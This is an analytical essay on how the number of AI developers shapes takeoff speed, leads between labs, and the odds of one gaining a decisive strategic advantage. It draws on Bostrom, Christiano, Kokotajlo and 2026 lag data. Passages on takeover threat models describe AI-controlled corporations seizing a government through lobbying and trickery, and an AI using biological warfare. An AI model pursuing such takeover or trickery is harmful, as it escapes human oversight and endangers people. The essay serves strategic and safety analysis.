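# How the number of AI developers affects takeoff speed and strategic incentives

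## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. In a gradual takeoff, which lasts years, weaker systems will have changed the economy before the strongest ones arrive, and several developers are likely to have similar capabilities at the same time. A developer is any private or state organisation that trains its own advanced AI systems, whether a company such as OpenAI or Google or a government programme. "Project" and "lab" mean the same thing as "developer".

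The question is how the number of AI developers affects the speed of progress and what each developer does. More developers could speed progress up, because they can try more approaches and each has a reason to hurry. They could also slow it down, because they split the available chips and researchers between them, repeat one another's experiments and keep their best results secret. A developer with one distant rival can survive a delay that might be ruinous for a developer with nine close ones. These two situations differ in both the number of rivals and how close they are, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from failing to separate the two.

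The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in calendar time unless otherwise specified. A six-month lead means much more when the technology is doubling every few weeks than when it is improving slowly. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

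A world is multipolar if several independent actors hold comparable power. Some writers count AI systems instead of organisations. *The polarity problem draft*, for example, calls a scenario unipolar if a single artificial superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. The two counts can differ, because one company could run many separate systems, and several companies could run near-copies of the same one. The relevant count for this question is the number of developers.

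### Bostrom's link between speed and number

Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary human adult in general intellectual ability and ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual capability of humanity. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

Bostrom estimated the number of leading projects by comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between a leader and its nearest follower. He based the gap on six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb, the first satellite launch and the first human spaceflight. The follower arrived very approximately 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months after the leader. If gaps in AI are similar, a takeoff that lasts a few days will end before the second project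 begins its own, while several projects will be taking off at once if the process lasts decades. For a moderate takeoff, he wrote that "it could easily go either way".

Six cases from one rivalry are weak evidence for the typical gap, and they range from one month to five years. But every gap in that range is longer than a takeoff of a few days and shorter than one of several decades, so the exact figure matters only for takeoffs of intermediate length.

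Bostrom added a qualification that summaries of his view tend to omit: several projects can go through a takeoff together and still end up far apart. He compared them to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the first reaches the top and starts downhill, the gap between them grows, even though neither has become a better cyclist.

In Bostrom's numerical example, a takeoff lasts one year, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. A project takes nine months to go from the human level to what he called the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. It takes another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the rival, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive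 strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap for six months.

The result depends on a fairly sharp crossover. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group's discussion of this chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014), the host pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast then. If so, the leader pulls away only in the final stretch. If that stretch is longer and more gradual, the rival has more time to respond.

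### What "gradual" came to mean

Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable, so the branch of his argument with many projects was the one he least expected. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defended a view much closer to that branch, arguing for a continuous and more widely spread acceleration over a breakthrough within a small group. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore have a slightly worse version of very powerful AI before anybody has the real one, and the worse version will already transform the economy and military affairs.

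He also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes this test alongside Bostrom's three classes.

A takeoff can pass this test and still feel abrupt to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a very simple economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is just human output plus AI output. Let AI output triple every year, and hold human output at 100. The figures then work out like this:

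| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 1 and year 5, and a rise in human output of about 2.5 per cent over those four years would complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes immediately afterwards, so this takeoff counts as slow, though hardly anyone would have noticed it in the growth figures in year 2. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would first double within a year as AI went from half of human output to twice human output. Total output would have grown only about 50 per cent in the four years before that, so the takeoff would not count as slow.

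Bostrom and Christiano use "slow" differently. Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or longer. Christiano's can take a handful of years, which puts it in Bostrom's moderate class, where he thought there could be either one leading project or several. People who combine Bostrom's claim that a slow takeoff produces many comparable projects with Christiano's claim that takeoff will be slow are therefore using the word in two senses, and the two claims together don't show that there will be many comparable projects. The output test doesn't settle the number either, because it measures only world output, and one enormous firm or fifty mid-sized ones could produce the same curve.

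Christiano had separate reasons to doubt that one project would end up dominant. In the 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Part of his case was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise in productivity, and would account for only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise.

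He allowed one exception, which he thought unlikely. If people suddenly discovered that a particular resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, was worth far more than anyone had thought, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. Kokotajlo (2019), however, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might pull far enough ahead to gain such an advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

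### Number, distance and total resources

The question "how many developers are there?" combines three separate quantities: the number of developers, how far ahead some are of others, and the field's total resources, meaning all the money, chips and skilled people devoted to advanced AI.

Total resources are the easiest to overlook. Bostrom treated the speed at which a system improves as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. That effort comes from the project that owns the system, the outside world, and eventually the system itself. All three can change. A project that begins to look promising may attract new investment, and if its achievements are public, outside effort may also grow as other powers rush to compete. So a new developer can be a sign that the field is growing, but it isn't always.

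Suppose that two developers have 100,000 chips each, and a third one appears.

| | Developers | Chips per developer | Chips in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| The newcomer brings new money and new chips | 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| The newcomer takes an equal share of the old chips | 3 | about 66,700 | 200,000 |

The number of developers goes from two to three in both cases, and almost everything else differs. When the newcomer brings its own chips, the older developers can carry on exactly as before, and the field as a whole has half as much computing power again. It would be odd if progress slowed, unless the older two reacted badly, for instance by no longer publishing what they find. When the chips are merely divided further, the field has gained nothing in total and the largest training run that any single developer can attempt has shrunk by a third.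 Whether progress speeds up or slows down then turns on how much three smaller programmes discover compared with two larger ones, and on how much of it reaches the others. (Knowledge that gets from one developer to others by publication, copying, staff moves or theft is called spillover.)

Most new developers will both take resources from rivals and add to the total. A newcomer with fresh capital has to buy chips from the same few factories as everyone else, so in the short run it gets some of them by outbidding rivals, and its money pays for more production only later. The effect of a developer's disappearance also depends on what happens to its resources. A merger that pools two stocks of chips differs from a bankruptcy after which the investors take their money out of AI altogether.

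The number of AI developers depends on how far behind the frontier an organisation can be and still be counted. There might be three developers within two months of the frontier and fifteen within two years, so a claim about "the number of developers" has no definite meaning without a cutoff. An organisation that trains models two years behind the frontier is still a developer, but it puts little pressure on the leader.

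Bostrom's later work shows how easily the number of developers and the distance between them can change together. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if developers published their code and scientific ideas. Everyone would then have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom expected this to bring more actors near the state of the art and make the race among them closer.

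The harms Bostrom feared from it have different causes, however. One harm, that the leader can no longer pause, depends on how far ahead the leader is. If making a finished system controllable takes six months of extra work, a leader whose nearest rival is three months behind cannot do that work without losing its lead, whether it has one such rival or twenty. Bostrom's other worries depend on the number of developers. The more competitors there are, the harder it is for all of them to agree to restraint, and a large enough group will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Two developers who are almost level cannot pause without falling behind, but they have much less trouble with the problems that come from numbers. A leader two years ahead of twenty others has time to pause, at least once, but would struggle to get all twenty to agree to restraint.

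### Choices that depend on other people's choices

A developer's behaviour depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and theirs depends on what they expect it to do. A standard game theory tool for analysing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. For example, when everyone at a concert is standing, they would all be more comfortable if they all sat, but anyone who sits alone can't see the stage, so everyone keeps standing.

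Racing means going faster, or taking fewer precautions, than a developer would without rivals. It is like standing up in an audience to get a better view. Pacing means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than is technically possible. A developer that paces alone may end up like the one person sitting while everyone else stands. A common rule is a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every developer at once, like an usher getting the entire hall to sit.

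The comparison to concert-goers standing up is incomplete because developers may help one another even as they compete. *Why Open Source?* (2026) presents a recent game-theoretic model of an AI race that centers on this possibility. In it, a team that releases its AI model gains improvements and reputation from outside contributors, and its competitors may also gain from access to the model.

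## Whether developers stay close together or one pulls ahead

Rivals learn from the models a developer releases, and also in ways the developer didn't choose. A leader that wants to pull away has to rely on things others can't easily copy, such as chips, income and methods it has kept secret.

### How followers catch up

When a method is published in a paper, every developer gets access to it on the same day. Those furthest behind gain the most from it because they had the most left to learn.

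Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download and run one of these open-weight models, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Release is permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people can keep copying, modifying and running an open-weight model on private systems whatever its developer later decides. A follower can therefore start from a model that another developer paid to train.

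Developers can learn from closed models too, by using their answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate the replies. This requires only a customer's access. In late July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were doing this illicitly, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the closed frontier. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. It is hard to judge from outside how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation, because a model that has learned from another's answers can look much like one that learned the same things independently.

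Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Meta may be an example. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received, it recruited researchers for a new lab in the summer of 2025, and the lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into one number. For comparison, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a month before Muse Spark, scores 157.7. Meta also had a lot of money and chips, so recruiting doesn't fully explain Muse Spark's performance.

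Finally, reaching any given capability takes less computation over time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, about the same as the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 86 times as many arithmetic operations as training Kimi. It marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even if it is five times too high, the reduction is large for half a year. Epoch AI also reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which would make it hard for a developer to keep a market advantage without improving its models.

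### What keeps developers apart

Falling costs help followers, but a developer with a bigger budget can afford each level of capability sooner. Suppose the cost of reaching any given level falls by two thirds every year. A developer with one ninth of the leader's budget will then reach each level two years after the leader, even if it knows everything the leader knows. To close the gap, it has to get more chips or use them better.

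How well a developer uses its chips can matter a lot. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than a seventh of the training compute of Grok 4, yet GPT-5 came out a month later with a slightly higher score. Both estimates are speculative, but the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model, and the company with the most chips may not have the most capable model.

A company that sells access to a closed model earns money without revealing how it made the model, and can spend that money on chips for the next one. Followers threaten this income well before they overtake the leader. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks on which Anthropic had built annual revenue of more than $65 billion. @IT reports that Kimi K3 costs about half as much to use as Anthropic's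 Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that Chinese models' share of the text businesses process through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, rose from 4.5 per cent at the start of 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. That figure leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it doesn't represent the whole market, but it suggests that customers with a free choice will often take a cheaper model that is good enough.

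The followers' own finances are no stronger. Open-weight models cost a great deal to develop, and the head of Amazon's cloud business has remarked that many of them have no clear way of earning it back. This may be one reason why some developers are becoming less open. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and @IT notes that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown. If this continues, one of the main routes for catching up will narrow. (A leader can also hoard its methods deliberately, for strategic reasons.)

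The newest way for one developer to pull ahead is to use AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how often the company's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, complete research work without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI measured these rates on its own staff and tasks, and it still describes people as central to the work.

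Such tools help a developer pull ahead only if its rivals have nothing as good. A company that sells its best model also speeds up its rivals' work somewhat, but it can use the model earlier and more heavily than they can. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its models, while a rival would have to pay the list price for the same usage.

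### What a month's lead is worth

If two developers follow exactly the same path a month apart and capability doubles every *T* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*T*. When capability doubles yearly, the factor is about 1.06, a difference that customers might not notice. When it doubles monthly, the factor is 2. When it doubles weekly, the factor is about 20, because capability doubles a little over four times in a month.

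The follower is exactly one month behind in all three cases. Only the pace has changed, as with Bostrom's two cyclists on the hill.

No existing index measures capability in units whose doubling has an obvious practical meaning. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, and a model with a score of 300 would not be "twice as capable" as GPT-5 in any useful sense. So the factors of 1.06, 2 and 20 show how a constant delay produces a larger gap when growth is faster, but not what a developer could do with a twentyfold advantage.

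### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be to give a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff. He began with the past 300 years, when he thought the strongest state could on several occasions have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 in the world of 1910. A state thirty years ahead of all the others would therefore have dominated them, though no state ever had such a lead.

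Christiano had said he expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. The argument goes that the necessary lead would then shrink in proportion, from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. The remaining question was whether a developer could keep one for a few years, and Kokotajlo thought one might. He saw a 30 per cent or greater chance that a gradual takeoff would include a project able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

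In a simple model, one project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which some people had argued was necessary. Each project discovers innovations and decides whether to publish or hoard them, and each can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard therefore has access to more innovations than any other project, even though the others produce far more in total.

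His argument also required the hoard to stay secret. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he didn't expect to speed up tenfold along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy has far more places to leak from than one company. A hoarding company also wouldn't necessarily run out of money, since the AI company DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept paying.

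In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet", with the first a year ahead of the second. Spying and sales cut the lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months is still an enormous lead. He equated this lead to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at ten to a hundred times the old pace, six months of progress equals 5 to 50 years' worth. It reaches his threshold of thirty years only if the speed-up is at least sixtyfold.

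The historical premise is also weaker than it sounds. A German army that landed in 1910 would have found nobody able to supply enough fuel of the right quality. In naval history, a better warship design could give little lasting advantage, because factories were harder to copy than designs, and any country with good shipyards could copy a new type of ship and compete on equal terms again. If chips matter in AI the way shipyards did in naval competition, a stock of secret methods will give less advantage than Kokotajlo assumed.

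### The error he found

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, identifies a different mistake that he says none of his critics had caught. He had mixed up two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower will need to get as many ideas as the leader has now.

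The mistake shows up in a slightly richer version of his model, in which a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose at first that every project hoards all its ideas and doubles them every year, and that the leader is a year ahead. The leader has 100 ideas when the follower has 50, then 200 against 100, then 400 against 200. Its lead grows from 50 ideas to 200 but remains one year. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed.

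Now suppose the leader discovers only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public sources, which the follower can also use. In the car analogy, most of the acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the follower trails by far fewer seconds.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader starts 90 ideas ahead and the whole field then speeds up tenfold for a year.

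| | At the old pace | After a year at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Public ideas that both gain per year | 27 | 270 |
| Ideas the leader finds itself per year | 3 | 30 |
| Ideas the follower finds itself per year | 2 | 20 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 90 | 100 |
| Time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's present stock | 3.1 years | about 4 months |

The leader's lead in time shrinks even though it has added to its hoard faster than the follower has. The follower now gains 290 ideas a year instead of 29, so 100 ideas delay it by only about four months. To keep a lead of three years, the leader would need about 870 ideas that the follower lacks. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

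A reader objected that the ability to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case a shrinking lead in time wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe," admitted that his model was rough, and agreed that a better one would tie the advantage directly to ideas. He added that historical data would support such a model if they showed that the lead needed to dominate, measured in years, had shrunk in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

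With the numbers above, the objection changes how the lead is counted but not the result. Thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new pace both produce 870 ideas. The leader was 90 ideas ahead before the acceleration and is 100 ahead after it, so by either measure it has about a tenth of the lead it needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and the faster pace has barely brought it closer. The original argument fails because a developer with a three-year lead at the old pace, worth 90 ideas, does not keep a three-year lead at the new pace, which would require being 870 ideas ahead.

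If power depends instead on the ratio between the two stocks of ideas, the leader loses ground. It starts with 1,090 ideas against 1,000 and a year later has 1,390 against 1,290, so its advantage falls from 9 per cent to just under 8. But the total number of ideas may hardly matter. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, which predates this exchange, argues that a fairly small edge in one crucial capability could be enough, especially where attack is easier than defence. Its example is an AI whose skill at biological warfare exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself, and which has just enough skill in logistics and production to rebuild afterwards. A developer with a short general lead could then become dangerous, and so could a second developer with a different speciality at the same time, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could each have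 destroyed the other.

Another reader returned to the point about leaks, arguing that if technology speeds up but secrets don't leak any faster, the leader should be able to keep more of its discoveries to itself than companies did in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this mattered but wasn't sure it outweighed the automatic shrinking of the lead.

The disagreement is mainly about how much of the leader's progress it produces itself and keeps from rivals. If that share is 10 per cent, nearly all its progress comes from advances that its rivals can also use. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage, though he offered no calculation. AI research agents could raise the leader's share if the best of them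 stay inside the company that built them. At the extreme, where every developer relies only on its own discoveries, a lead measured in months lasts.

### Why a state is different from a firm

Christiano accepted part of the argument. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He rejected the same conclusion for companies.

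Size accounts for much of the difference. A thirty-year technological lead might be plenty for a great power but far too little for a company, because the company starts so much smaller. A state with a quarter of the world's resources needs to double its resources twice, relative to everyone else, to match today's world total. A company that spends $1 billion a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of world output and needs almost seventeen doublings. AI companies have grown a great deal since 2019, but even one with revenue of $65 billion a year would need about eleven.

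Companies and governments also differ in how they can fund a project that keeps its technology to itself. A company that does this gives up the income that its rivals use to buy chips. Investors may cover the loss for several years in a normal economy, but if AI makes the economy grow very fast, those who can afford the leading project one year may be unable to afford it two years later. A company can reduce the loss by selling answers while hiding its methods, as search engines have always done. A government has the simpler option of taxing the whole booming economy and spending the revenue on a project that sells nothing.

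Kokotajlo responded that small groups have often taken control of large ones. He pictured a corporation using advanced AI to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, rather than going to war with the United States. He usually assumed that AI systems had taken control of the corporation first. If such a takeover is possible, the corporation's share of world output is the wrong thing to measure. But the corporation would need an advantage in persuasion and politics, which a lead in general research doesn't guarantee.

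### How close developers were in 2026

By public measures, the leading developers are close together. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has lasted nearly as long since. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, to the summer of 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

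That count is of models rather than companies, so first place looks less stable than it is. In the first five entries of Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI twice replaced its own model, o1-mini with o1 and o3 with o3-pro. A company could produce the same median without ever losing first place by releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks.

The scores are better evidence. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At 14 points a year, the gap between the first and last is less than four months of progress. The uncertainty range around each score is wider than that gap, so their order is somewhat uncertain.

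Researchers have studied how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier more thoroughly than the gaps between the leading companies. This lag roughly indicates how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leaders. Because most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, it also roughly indicates the gap between American and Chinese developers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the latest date on which the frontier had not been significantly ahead of it. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

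This result depends on how "not significantly ahead" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in points also suggests the longer figure. It was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

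In July 2026, AISI looked at hacking ability alone. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. One simulation involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

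The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were from November 2025 and February 2026, so the gap may be closing less than it appears. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its GLM-5.2 result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. That estimate used Epoch AI's separate index for cyber capabilities, so the difference from AISI's figure could be due to the tests as much as to any real change.

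*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent comparison, dated 3 December 2026, used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, designed for comparing models across time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

| Measured by | What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 if strictly matched) |
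| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, general index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time that had passed since then, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore lower than an average over several months, even for the same developers.

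It's also easy to see trends in these figures that aren't there. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the projection, and found that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was almost flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging the whole history by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent on a test, followers can catch up on that test without catching up anywhere else.

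The evidence seems to support a lag of three to seven months. With that lag, the leader would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as capable if capability doubled yearly, and 8 to 128 times as capable if it doubled monthly. A model several months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

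### What released models can't show

All of these measurements use the dates when developers released their models, not when they built them. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its follower releases each model immediately. A public lag of three months then means a real lag of seven. The public figure is correct if both wait equally long, and too high if the follower waits longer. Raschka mentions that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI expects its own figure to be too low for two reasons. The leading closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

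Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can happen in the interval. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

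A developer's best internal model affects the speed of its research more than its best public model does, because its staff can use the internal model straight away. A leader might stop releasing models and put all its resources into its own research. The public frontier would then stop advancing, and followers would catch up with it within months. The measured gap would fall towards zero even as the real gap grew.

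## How dividing compute and research among developers changes the pace

A developer that keeps its results secret may slow the whole field, because its rivals have to rediscover them. One way to see how large this effect could be is to compare a single project that has all the world's AI chips and researchers with several developers that split the same total equally.

### What division costs

Dividing compute among developers makes the largest training run smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If four developers each train with a quarter of the compute, their best models will score about 9 points lower than a model trained with all of it. At the recent pace of 14 points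 a year, that is nearly eight months of progress.

The four developers lose those eight months only once. If they then improved their methods as fast as the pooled project would have, they would stay eight months behind it. Whether they can depends on their research, which uses most of a developer's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

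A small developer could match the largest run of a project that pooled the whole field's compute if it gave up enough experiments. Suppose the pooled project has 100 units of compute and spends 10 on its final run and 90 on experiments. If four developers with 25 units each do an equally large run, each has 15 left for experiments. Together they have 60 units for experiments, a third less than the pooled project.

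Some of the remaining experiments will repeat one another. If four teams each want to know whether a new way of ordering the training data helps, they will run four experiments to learn one fact. If they keep their failures private, they will also try ideas that other teams have already found don't work.

### What it can gain

Separate developers may try different approaches. Suppose there are four possible approaches, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. A project that tries only one succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while four developers that each try a different one have a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The advantage disappears if all four choose the same approach, and a single project can get the same advantage by running four teams that each try a different one.

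*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) shows how much parallel search can achieve inside one project. AI agents looked for better ways to train a small language model, using a five-minute training run for each experiment. A group of agents divided itself into three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser. The group needed 34 experiments to reach a level that a single agent reached after 65. In a second test, where both started from an already improved model, the group found seven further improvements in 93 experiments. The single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the first change that had worked for the group.

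However, large organisations may be bad at this kind of search. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). According to the paper, a merger would probably speed up the work by pooling compute and slow it down by adding bureaucracy and reducing innovation. The paper does not settle which effect would be larger.

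### Four developers and a square root

As a simple model, suppose that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute gives twice the speed, and that researchers are divided in the same proportions as chips. A pooled project with one unit of compute runs at speed 1. If four developers have a quarter of a unit each, each one alone runs at the square root of 1/4, or 0.5.

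Now let each developer also gain a fraction *f* of what the other three produce. Its speed becomes

0.5 + 3 × 0.5*f* = 0.5(1 + 3*f*).

At *f* = 1/3 this equals 1, so each of the four developers moves as fast as the pooled project. At *f* = 1, when everybody gets everything, each moves twice as fast as the pooled project.

Sharing results late slows progress less than never sharing them, which lowers *f* permanently. If research runs at a steady pace and every result reaches the other developers four months late, then after the first four months each developer receives results as fast as its rivals produce them, so *f* is effectively 1. If research is accelerating, the delay still slows progress somewhat, because the results arriving now date from four months ago, when rivals were producing fewer.

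The same calculation works for any number of equal developers:

| Developers | Speed of each alone | Share of others' results needed to match the pooled project | Speed with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 33% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 25% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 10 |

The last row is hard to believe. A hundred developers with 1 per cent of the chips each would advance ten times as fast as one project with all of them, and ten thousand would advance a hundred times as fast. The model implies this because it assumes that diminishing returns apply separately to each developer. A developer's first chips then add more than its later ones, so in the model, dividing the same chips among more developers always speeds up progress.

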